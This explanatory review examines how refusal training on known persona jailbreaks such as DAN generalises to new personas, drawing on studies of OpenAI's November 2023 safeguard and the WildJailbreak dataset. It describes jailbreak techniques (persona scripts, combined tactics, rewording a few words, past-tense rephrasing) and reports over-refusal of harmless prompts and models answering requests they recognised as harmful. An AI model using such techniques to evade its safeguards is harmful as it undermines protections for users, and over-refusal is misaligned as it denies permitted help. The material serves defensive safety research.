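# Refusal training on known persona jailbreaks and how far it protects against new personas

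## What persona jailbreaks and refusal training are, and what counts as a new persona

A persona jailbreak is a prompt that assigns a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) a character in order to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Companies that turn language models into chat assistants train them to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A persona jailbreak keeps the dangerous request the same but has the model answer it as the character. The best-known character is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a supposed alter ego of the chatbot that has none of its rules.

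Developers can collect the persona prompts that work and train the model to refuse them, which stops those prompts. How far this protects against a character nobody has written yet depends on whether the model learned to recognise a harmful request under any persona or only the wording of the prompts in its training data.

### How a model learns to refuse

A freshly trained language model continues whatever text it gets and doesn't tend to refuse. Developers then teach it to refuse through refusal training, which is fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) on harmful requests paired with refusals or with preferences for refusals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of data.

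Demonstrations pair a harmful request x with a good response y, usually a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning then makes that response more probable, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), by minimising

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to the next token. Preference pairs hold two responses to the same request, a safe one y⁺ and a harmful one y⁻, with a label saying which is better. Developers can learn from such pairs through reinforcement learning, or more directly through a method called direct preference optimisation. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, write its loss for requests wrapped in a persona:

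L = − log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π₀ is a fixed reference model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls when the model favours the safe response over the harmful one by a wider margin than the reference model does.

Developers mix ordinary requests with helpful answers into this data, because a model trained only on refusals could avoid harmful answers by refusing everything. Even with a good mix, the effect may be shallow. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that most of the change is in the first few tokens of the response, so the model has mainly learned how to begin a refusal.

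### What a persona prompt changes

Before post-training, a language model can continue a text in the voice of whichever character the text suggests. Post-training, which includes refusal training, teaches it to play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles and averaged its activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) for each role. The roles differed most along a scale from bards, ghosts and other theatrical figures to consultants and evaluators, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme.

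Lu and colleagues then pushed the activations along this line. Pushing them away from the assistant's end made the models more willing to fully adopt another identity, while keeping them within their normal range made persona jailbreaks less successful. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. On this account, refusing is partly a behavior of the assistant character, so a prompt that replaces the character makes refusal weaker.

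*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though for models that do not use the transformer design behind most current assistants. A role-play attack succeeded 38.0% of the time when researchers strengthened the internal signal for refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona signal, and 17.5% when they did both. The two signals were related differently in the transformers tested, so these figures may not apply to transformers.

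Other researchers describe the problem without reference to characters. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance: the intent stays the same, the surface of the prompt changes, and the model's behaviour changes with the surface. Li and colleagues turn this into a condition that an ideal model would meet. For every harmful request q and every persona p,

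π(safe response | p, q) ≈ π(safe response | q)

The persona may still change the style of the answer. It should not change whether the answer is safe.

### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training is refusal training in which the requests come wrapped in attacks that someone found or generated beforehand. Shah and colleagues describe it as a loop of two steps: search for inputs that break the model, train the model to behave correctly on them, and repeat. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give the objective behind the loop. In words and symbols, training should choose the model's parameters θ so as to

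minimise over θ: the average over harmful requests x of [ the maximum over x′ in A(x) of Pr( h(x, y) = 1 ) ]

where A(x) is the set of all prompts an attacker could build from x, y is the model's response to the attacked prompt x′, and h(x, y) is 1 if the response gives the harmful help and 0 otherwise. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, and the outer minimum is the developer's reply to it.

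For persona jailbreaks, A(x) holds the request wrapped in every persona that anyone could write. Nobody can compute a maximum over that set. Developers replace it with a finite collection, P_train, and the replacement can only err in one direction:

maximum over P_train ≤ maximum over all personas

Under this objective, a model can therefore drive the left side to zero while the right side stays high. Only generalisation can close the gap, and whether it does has to be tested empirically.

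Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, make the same point with a distinction from learning theory. Population robust risk is the expected worst-case loss over everything people might write, and empirical robust risk is the expected worst-case loss over the examples in the dataset. They argue that earlier methods focused on finding the worst small disturbance around each training example and did not address how little of natural language the examples covered. As a result, a model may refuse an elaborate machine-optimised attack but answer the same request in another language.

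In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts at each. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, and from 23% to 98% against R2D2, a model adversarially trained against machine-optimised strings. These models are long out of date, but R2D2 shows that a defence against one kind of attack can give little protection against a much simpler one.

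The outer step is also an approximation, because developers usually train the model towards one prescribed refusal for each attacked prompt. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced an adversarially trained model to begin its response with the opening words of a compliant answer, it tended to keep complying or produce broken text. Its training had made set refusals more probable and particular harmful answers less probable, but they argue that this does not determine whether the model will stop complying once it has started.

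### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge, human or automatic, rates as a harmful answer. Over N attempts,

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Li and colleagues define the ASR of a persona p by holding p fixed and averaging over harmful requests. Some researchers instead count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. The choice makes a large difference. Against GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rewording succeeded on 57% of requests with one attempt and on 88% within 20 attempts.

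Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Over M harmless prompts b with responses c,

over-refusal rate = (1/M) · Σⱼ r(bⱼ, cⱼ)

where r is 1 if the response is a refusal. An ASR without this second rate says little about a defence, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests with a refusal, added varying amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested on 50 other requests.

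| Refusals in the training mix | ASR, past-tense requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 5% mix appears to fix the problem completely in every column but the last. At 30%, the model refused most of the harmless requests in the test.

Those harmless requests shared their topics with the harmful ones, so they can expose a model that refuses because of sensitive words, but not one that refuses because a prompt is styled like a jailbreak. Testing for the second problem requires look-alikes, which are prompts written like a jailbreak that make a harmless request. Some developers also train on them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts and refusal rates on two sets of harmless ones, one of which consists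 of look-alikes.

### How new is a new persona?

Papers use "held out" for test prompts that differ from the training prompts in very different degrees. A rough scale, from the least new to the most:

1. **The same prompt with a new question.** The persona text is identical to one in the training data, and only the harmful request attached to it has changed.
2. **A reworded prompt.** The character and the argument are the same, in other words or another order.
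3. **A new persona using the same devices.** The character is different, but the prompt relies on familiar means, such as a fictional frame or a claim that the character has no rules.
4. **A persona from a different source.** Other people, or an automatic search, produced the prompt, without working from the training collection.
5. **An attack of another kind.** The prompt uses no persona at all; it may hide the request in a code, for instance, or change its tense.

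The steps are not perfectly ordered, since a persona from a different source can be closer in wording to the training set than a new one by the same author. The request and the attack also vary independently, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, lists hazards and attack mechanisms separately.

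Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 0% belongs near the bottom of the scale. Their test requests were new, but the same model, following the same instructions, had reworded both the training and the test requests. *On-Policy Consistency Training* likewise trained on 100 harmful requests in jailbroken form and tested on 100 different requests in the same format. Both results show generalisation to new questions but are not evidence about new personas.

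### What the model may have learned

If a model refuses all the persona jailbreaks used in its refusal training, there are at least three possible explanations.

A model trained to refuse known persona jailbreaks may have learned surface patterns that those jailbreaks share, such as wording, format or length, which don't depend on what is being asked. It should then fail when somebody rewords the jailbreaks, and it should refuse harmless prompts that have the same patterns. It may instead have learned to recognise harmful intent, in which case it should refuse the reworded jailbreaks and answer the harmless prompts. Or it may have learned to refuse all role-play, so that it refuses harmful requests that use any persona, including new ones, but also refuses harmless role-play.

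The figures below are invented, to show how the explanations come apart.

| What the model learned (invented figures) | ASR, collected prompts | ASR, reworded prompts | ASR, new personas | Refusal of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before training) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| Surface patterns | 2% | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| To refuse all role-play | 2% | 3% | 3% | 90% |
| To recognise harmful intent | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

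Testing only on the collected prompts does not distinguish the three trained models. Adding new personas identifies the one that learned surface patterns, and adding harmless prompts separates the other two. An attack without role-play would also separate them, because a habit of refusing role-play does not protect against it.

Real models will be mixtures, and some may also recognize that a request could be harmful and answer it anyway. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that OpenAI's o1 models sometimes did this, acknowledging the possible harm in their reasoning summaries. Wei and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, describe competing objectives, where training to follow instructions pulls against training to refuse. A model like that would fail on new personas without refusing harmless prompts that look similar, and more practice at spotting harmful requests would not obviously help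 it.

One concern with current benchmarks is that models may refuse a prompt because of its style. Maple and colleagues gave eight open models the same requests with and without a jailbreak. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average with the jailbreak, and role-play and template attacks were among the most effective. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues list several possible causes, including refusals triggered by features typical of jailbreaks, real robustness, judging errors and failure to understand the transformed prompt. They did not determine which was responsible, and their published results include no harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks, which could have settled the question.

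### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than intended. *TAP* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models (which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right), compared its test sets with its training data by shared words and word pairs. One well-known benchmark had been included in the training data, and all 100 of its prompts scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical, so the paper does not count it as held out. Not every developer checks for overlap, and the checks can miss it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts before the main model answers. An audit after training found overlap with the training data in 27.1% of a Russian test set but in only 0.07% of the same items translated into English, because it could not detect overlap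 across languages. A word-matching audit could also count a thoroughly reworded known persona as new.

A fixed set of prompts is a weaker test of a defence than an attacker who keeps revising. Developers can train on published prompts, which is one reason Maple and colleagues keep theirs secret, but even secret prompts don't change in response to the defence. In an adaptive attack, someone develops the prompts against the defended model itself. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Defences with a low attack success rate (ASR) on the fixed set had an ASR of up to 50.0% once the attacker could see the outcomes and revise the attack. Persona jailbreaks are a different attack, but a fixed set can understate their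 success for the same reason.

Then there is the judge, which is usually another model. If a judge catches a share R of truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of harmless ones, a model with a true ASR of a will appear to have

measured ASR = R · a + F · (1 − a)

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports the false positive rate F because it directly affects the measured ASR. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the job caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and Gao's figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. A perfectly safe model could therefore score well above zero, though plain refusals are probably easier to classify than the borderline responses in such a set. General chat models used as judges tended to miss harmful responses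 instead, and the worst caught only 6%. By the formula, a model that gave harmful answers half the time would score about 3% with that judge. However, Maple and colleagues found that their own language-model judges flagged safe responses too readily, so the direction of the error can't be assumed in advance.

Gao suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This works only if the tested model misbehaves about as often as the models in the labelled set, roughly 45% of the time. For a well-defended model, nearly every flag is false, so the correction lowers the ASR far too little.

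When Gao presented a harmful answer as a line spoken by a character in a novel, with the harmful text unchanged, the chat-model judges reversed between 41% and 60% of their correct verdicts, compared with 1.5% for the dedicated classifier. Two of the three chat-model samples were small, at 16 and 47 answers. Still, a successful persona jailbreak tends to produce an answer in character, so a chat model acting as judge may miss harm most often in the responses that a test of new personas needs it to catch.

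## The DAN prompts and OpenAI's safeguard of November 2023

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that refused most of the persona jailbreaks people had shared online that year. Shen, Chen and colleagues, who had been collecting those prompts, tested them on the new version in *Do Anything Now* (2023), then changed a few words and tested them again. The study appeared at the security conference ACM CCS in 2024, and its models are long out of date. But it is a rare outside test of a defence that a large company had deployed, and it includes some of the controls needed to tell what the defence responds to.

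### How users revised DAN

DAN is almost as old as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) cites a 2022 Reddit post titled "DAN is my new friend". The first DAN prompt in Shen and colleagues' data is from 8 January 2023, and about a month later variants were appearing in other Reddit forums and on Discord.

OpenAI blocked some of these prompts, and users rewrote them. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN and found that the older ones succeeded less often, which it attributed to OpenAI noticing and banning them. The newest version worked in all 200 attempts.

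Shen and colleagues tracked this on a larger scale. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets, and classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' tags. In total, 803 accounts posted the jailbreaks, nearly four in five of them only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average. The busiest shared 36 over 250 days and soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

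Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another and linking prompts that were similar enough. This gave 131 groups, which they call communities, though only 11 had nine or more prompts. One consists of the original DAN and its close variants. Others use a supposed developer mode of ChatGPT, an amoral character called AIM, or a pair of characters, one of whom always contradicts the other. Because the grouping is based on wording, a prompt that renames DAN but keeps the script belongs to the same community, while one that expresses the same idea in different words could start a new community.

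Renaming the character doesn't seem to affect the attack much. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts and noticed that many DAN variants differed only in the character's name and worked about equally well. They then edited the AIM prompt piece by piece. Giving AIM an ordinary name made little difference, but removing the statements about its lack of ethics, or about never refusing, cut the success rate by almost half. A renamed DAN is therefore hardly a new persona, and any defence that stops the original ought to stop it too.

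Developers could not collect every prompt as soon as it appeared. In one community that began on Discord, users asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Those prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

### The test

Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 large communities: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times with every prompt:

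13 topics × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 communities × 5 prompts = 107,250 samples

They ran this set on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and the open models ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 0.685, and the best prompt reached 0.998. Five prompts had an ASR above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

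A success in these figures is any response that answers the question, and not all the questions were dangerous. With no persona, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions across all 13 topics, and between 78% and 97% of those on legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying. The effect of the prompts is clearer on illegal activity, where the success rate rose from 5.3% without a persona to a mean of 51.7% with one.

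Some of the prompts were also poor general-purpose jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, reviewed 2,674 prompts that the same collection labels as jailbreaks and set aside 1,036 as role-play stories written for one purpose, usually explicit content. Such stories don't work for arbitrary requests. For example, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 wrote a set of campaign emails when asked directly but declined when a role-play prompt came first, because writing emails didn't fit the character.

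The judge was ChatGLM, one of the six tested models. On 400 hand-labelled responses it was right about 90% of the time, and its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly counted about 14% of non-answers as answers.

### The release of 6 November

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using the 55 prompts from the large communities and 129 drawn at random from the smaller ones.

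| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Bare questions | 55 main prompts, mean ASR | 55 main prompts, best | 129 other prompts, mean ASR | 129 other prompts, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

In November, 39 of the 55 main prompts (70.9%) had an attack success rate (ASR) below 0.1, including several that had been among the most effective in June.

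The column for bare questions is the most informative one, because it barely moved.

Adding a persona prompt cut the share of questions the November version answered from 42% to 10%, although OpenAI had not made the model more cautious about the questions themselves. A model that responded only to the underlying question would have answered about as often with the persona as without it, which is the condition Li and colleagues set for an ideal model.

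Shen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 harmless questions, such as the result of 1 + 1, using the prompts that had stopped working, and it still refused. This was a small version of the look-alike test, which the model failed. They give no refusal rate and name only one question, so how often this happened is unknown, but the result fits the figures in the table.

The judge's false positives alone could account for the mean of 0.103, so the safeguard may have worked almost completely against the typical prompt.

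The safeguard also worked on the 129 prompts from smaller communities, whose ASR fell from 0.614 to 0.162. Three of them still had an ASR above 0.8, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT. The drop would be good evidence of generalisation to new personas if OpenAI had never seen those prompts, but they came from the same forums and websites, so OpenAI could have collected them too. The main set has the same problem. In five of the 11 large communities, the latest prompt dates from after the release, so OpenAI may not have had those texts, but Shen and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

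### Changing a few words

Shen and colleagues next changed 1%, 5% or 10% of the words in the 55 prompts and left the questions unchanged. The average jailbreak prompt in their collection is 555 tokens long, or roughly 460 words at the ratio in Yu and colleagues' collection, where 355 tokens correspond to about 293 words.

| Share of words changed | Words changed in an average prompt | Mean ASR | ASR of the best prompt |
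|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| 1% | about 5 | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| 5% | about 23 | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| 10% | about 46 | 0.279 | 0.857 |

Changing five words on a page more than doubled the mean ASR. The character, its supposed lack of rules and the harmful question stayed the same, so a model that had learned to recognise any of these should not have been affected much.

People usually quote the figures in the last column, which make the safeguard look weaker than it was because each is the maximum over all the prompts. The best prompt may also differ from row to row. The mean better reflects the typical prompt. It peaks at 0.388, which recovers only about half of what the prompts had lost since June, and then drops when more words change. Heavier changes may have damaged the prompts themselves, making them less effective on any model. Running the changed prompts on the June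 version would have settled this, but Shen and colleagues report results only for November.

Shen and colleagues report that a typical prompt needed seven to ten rewordings to beat its original ASR, and the best prompt needed two to four. It is unclear how much the ASRs in the table depend on these repeated tries. If they do, part of the increase comes only from the extra attempts. A real attacker would also make repeated attempts, so the figures may still be a realistic measure of risk.

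This experiment tested reworded prompts, which are step 2 on the novelty scale, and included no newly written personas. The two tables don't quite support the idea that a defence which weakens at step 2 does worse still at step 3. The 129 prompts from other communities differ far more from the main 55 than a version with five changed words does, yet their mean ASR in November was lower (0.162 against 0.269). Either OpenAI had collected those prompts as well, or the safeguard covered a range of jailbreaks written in ordinary prose and worked less well on altered text in particular. The data don't show which.

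### Training, a filter or both

OpenAI did not say what it had changed, and Shen and colleagues call the mechanism an "undisclosed safeguard". It may have been refusal training on collected jailbreaks, a separate filter that screened prompts, or both.

The refusal of 1 + 1 fits a filter well, since a filter that recognises the persona text can block the prompt whatever question follows. It also fits refusal training. If every DAN prompt in the training data ends in a refusal, training doesn't require the model to use the question, which is a small part of the prompt. In Yu and colleagues' data, the jailbreak prompts average 293 words, while the harmful questions average between 7 and 16, depending on the topic.

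A list of banned texts would not explain the results, because changing five words would have defeated it and returned the mean ASR to somewhere near 0.67. Switching on OpenAI's public moderation tool does not seem to explain them either. When Shen and colleagues tested that tool on the March version, it lowered the mean ASR by 0.091, while the drop between June and November was 0.568.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) provides weak evidence that the safeguard came from training rather than a filter. It also compared the March, June and November versions, and found that manually written jailbreaks became less effective with the updates. OpenAI still offered all three versions, and the tests probably took place after the November release. If so, a filter in front of the whole service should have protected the older versions as well. The results would still fit a filter applied only to the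 new version.

The same paper tested a method in which the target model helps write a new prompt for each request, and its ASR stayed above 80% on every version. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) rates the November version the most resistant GPT-3.5 to the jailbreaks it tried, but in *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (2024) the November version was weaker than the June one against an automated attack. The November version was therefore more resistant to collected prompts, but this gain did not extend to every other kind of attack.

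The November result is indirect evidence about what refusal training teaches. It shows that a deployed safeguard depended heavily on wording, but not that refusal training was the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI used any or which prompts it included.

### Collected prompts since then

Later work has used the 2023 prompts mainly to test other defences, with mixed results. Piet and colleagues trained a guard model to detect jailbreaks, using one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and ran it on the following months of 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. When they retrained it every week on its own labels instead of new human ones, it missed about 0.3%, which suggests that new jailbreaks in that period were mostly close to older ones.

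That result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset were made by inserting different harmful questions into only 76 templates. Many of the later test prompts were therefore old templates with new questions, which is step 1 of the novelty scale. Piet and colleagues also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and so doesn't try to evade it.

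Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, found something similar with programs that automatically modify human-written jailbreaks. Even lightweight external defences stopped these attacks completely, because the resulting prompts had similar patterns. Whether rewording a known prompt defeats a defence evidently depends on the defence and on how much of the old pattern survives.

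Ordinary users may not try very hard to jailbreak models. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined real conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than other conversations, and that the models' answers became less toxic over time. If that is right, a defence against known prompts covers a good part of what people send. However, toxic language is a narrow measure, because a polite answer can contain dangerous instructions.

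DAN prompts can still work. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) studied a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to make a model break its rules, and found that DAN prompts were the most effective of the strategies that combine several techniques, with a success rate of 31.8% excluding one unusually easy task. The paper counts attempts by technique, so this figure may include DAN prompts that participants wrote or adapted themselves.

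Developers now have far more known jailbreaks to train on than OpenAI could have had in 2023. *SoK* (2025) describes a public dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, over 300 times the size of Shen and colleagues' collection. Yet known jailbreaks still work against many open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 of them on 15 such models, using a program that learns which jailbreak works best on each model, and reported an average attack success rate of up to 97%. Not all 70 are personas, and Shukla and colleagues left commercial models out of the main experiment because of the cost.

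## WildJailbreak: training on tactics collected from real users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduces WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts, each paired with the response a model should give. The researchers trained models on different parts of the dataset to see how each part affected the models' behaviour. Researchers can't tell from the GPT-3.5 release of November 2023 which training data leads to which behaviour.

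Jiang and colleagues' idea was to train models on jailbreak techniques instead of collected texts. They broke long scripts like the DAN prompt into separate moves, which they call tactics, and had language models combine the tactics into new prompts.

### From conversations to tactics

Jiang and colleagues started with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations between chatbots and users who had not been hired to attack them. They took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained open model, and kept the roughly 16,850 that got a harmful answer.

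They read roughly 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then processed every prompt in the set, extracting the plain request, matching parts of the text to known tactics, and proposing a new tactic where none fitted. This gave 105,438 tactics, many of them duplicates under different names. Grouping them by the similarity of their definitions left 5,688 clusters.

Some clusters are typical of persona jailbreaks, such as an imaginary character who carries out the request or an instruction to disregard ethics. Others concern tone or format, such as a content warning, a joke or irrelevant detail. The average prompt combined about six tactics. Prompts in three existing safety datasets had about two, so a model trained on those datasets had seen little that resembled a real jailbreak. The DAN prompts that Shen and colleagues collected combined about as many tactics as those in the chat logs,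 with an average of 6.6, but 666 of them yielded only 510 clusters, partly because there were fewer prompts.

### Four kinds of training data

WildJailbreak crosses two distinctions: whether the request is harmful, and whether the prompt is plain or written like a jailbreak.

| Kind | Prompts | How the prompts came about | Response in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote direct requests in 13 risk categories | A refusal from GPT-3.5 that explains itself |
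| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote harmless questions with alarming words or sensitive topics | A helpful answer |
| Jailbreak-styled harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 or Mixtral, an open model, rewrote the plain harmful requests using 2 to 7 tactics | The refusal of the plain version |
| Jailbreak-styled harmless | 78,706 | The same models rewrote the plain harmless questions in the same way | A helpful answer |

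The tactics came from the 500 most common clusters. Two classifiers then filtered out harmful rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful content. Jiang and colleagues also reduced the number of prompts with stock openings, such as "Imagine" or "You are a", so these wouldn't dominate.

WildJailbreak differs from a collection of known jailbreaks paired with refusals because it also includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The phrase "you are a" occurs 15,371 times in the harmful jailbreak-styled prompts and 17,159 times in the harmless ones. "Imagine you are" occurs 6,668 times in the harmful prompts and 11,588 times in the harmless ones. A model that refused whenever a prompt gave it a role would get a large part of its training data wrong.

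The match isn't perfect, though. "I want you" appears 9,141 times in the harmful prompts and 3,424 times in the look-alikes, so a few surface patterns still predict which answer is right. Jiang and colleagues' separate test prompts have a similar flaw. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the harmful ones average 142 tokens and the look-alikes 191, so a model could do somewhat better than chance on this test from length alone.

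### New prompts against the November safeguard

Jiang and colleagues made the 2,000 prompts in the harmful test set by wrapping requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in one to five tactics. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 46.8% of these prompts, and the November version, which had OpenAI's safeguard, to 43.9%. In Shen and colleagues' test, the same update had cut the mean ASR of collected prompts from 0.671 to 0.103.

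The two tests use different questions and different judges. Jiang and colleagues also kept only prompts that had worked on at least one weak model, which raises all the attack success rates. But both versions of GPT-3.5 faced the same filtered prompts, and the update made almost no difference. Whatever OpenAI changed in November protected GPT-3.5 against the prompts people had been sharing, but hardly at all against new combinations of ordinary tactics.

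### What each kind of data does

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on about 300,000 ordinary instruction examples. They first removed the refusals from that set because some responses began with a refusal and then complied. They also added up to 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 of each kind. Different runs left out the harmless half, the jailbreak-styled half, the plain half, or everything except one kind of harmful prompt, so no run left out exactly one kind.

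The DAN column below comes from 300 test prompts that combine Shen and colleagues' templates with requests from HarmBench. The last two columns measure over-refusal on look-alikes and on XSTest, a set of harmless, plainly worded questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to kill a computer process.

| WildJailbreak data in training | ASR, plain harmful | ASR, DAN | ASR, WildJailbreak test | Refusal, look-alikes | Refusal, XSTest |
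|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and styled | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Styled only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
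| Styled harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

Training only on plain refusal data taught the model to refuse direct requests, but it often complied when a request was disguised. The attack success rate (ASR) on direct requests fell from 59.1% to 1.9%, the lowest of any run, but the model still answered 57.5% of the jailbreak-styled prompts and 43.7% of the DAN prompts.

The gap runs the other way too. The model trained on harmful and harmless styled prompts, with no plain ones, refused nearly all styled harmful prompts but answered 20.8% of plain harmful ones. This is odd if the model had learned to recognise harmful requests despite their styling, since plain requests have no styling to hide the harm. If refusal depended only on what the user wants, training on either kind of harmful prompt should have led the model to refuse both.

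### Harmless examples that improve refusal

The harmless look-alikes in the training data guard against over-refusal. In the over-refusal column, both models that trained on styled harmful prompts without look-alikes refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes in the test. XSTest does not detect this problem. On that test, the model trained only on styled harmful prompts refused 7.2%, less than the model with no WildJailbreak data.

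The DAN results are more surprising. Training on styled harmful prompts alone left the ASR on DAN prompts at 44.3%. Adding look-alikes, which all teach the model to comply, lowered it to 16.0%. Adding harmless examples also lowered the ASR when the plain data was included, from 36.7% to 14.0%.

Reliance on surface patterns would explain this. Without harmless look-alikes, the model can learn the right responses in training by recognising the style of the prompts, which GPT-4 and Mixtral wrote by applying the tactics. People wrote the DAN prompts in a different style, so the refusals don't carry over. Once half of the styled prompts end in a helpful answer, style no longer predicts the response and the model has to rely on the request itself. The DAN prompts also contain harmful requests, so the refusals can then carry over to them.

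The runs with look-alikes also had more training examples in total, but that doesn't explain their better results. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied the amount of this data mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples. A model whose mix included only 10,000 styled prompts, about half of them harmless, had an ASR of 26.3% on DAN, much lower than that of the model trained on the full set of styled harmful prompts without look-alikes.

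| WildJailbreak examples added | ASR on DAN, all four kinds | ASR on DAN, styled only | ASR on DAN, plain only | ASR on WildJailbreak test, all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 72.5% |
| 2,000 | 33.7% | 42.0% | 57.7% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 24.7% | 26.3% | 53.0% | 6.0% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.0% | 56.0% | 4.6% |
| 40,000 | 12.3% | 10.3% | 41.7% | 4.5% |
| 60,000 | 14.3% | 10.7% | 46.3% | 2.3% |

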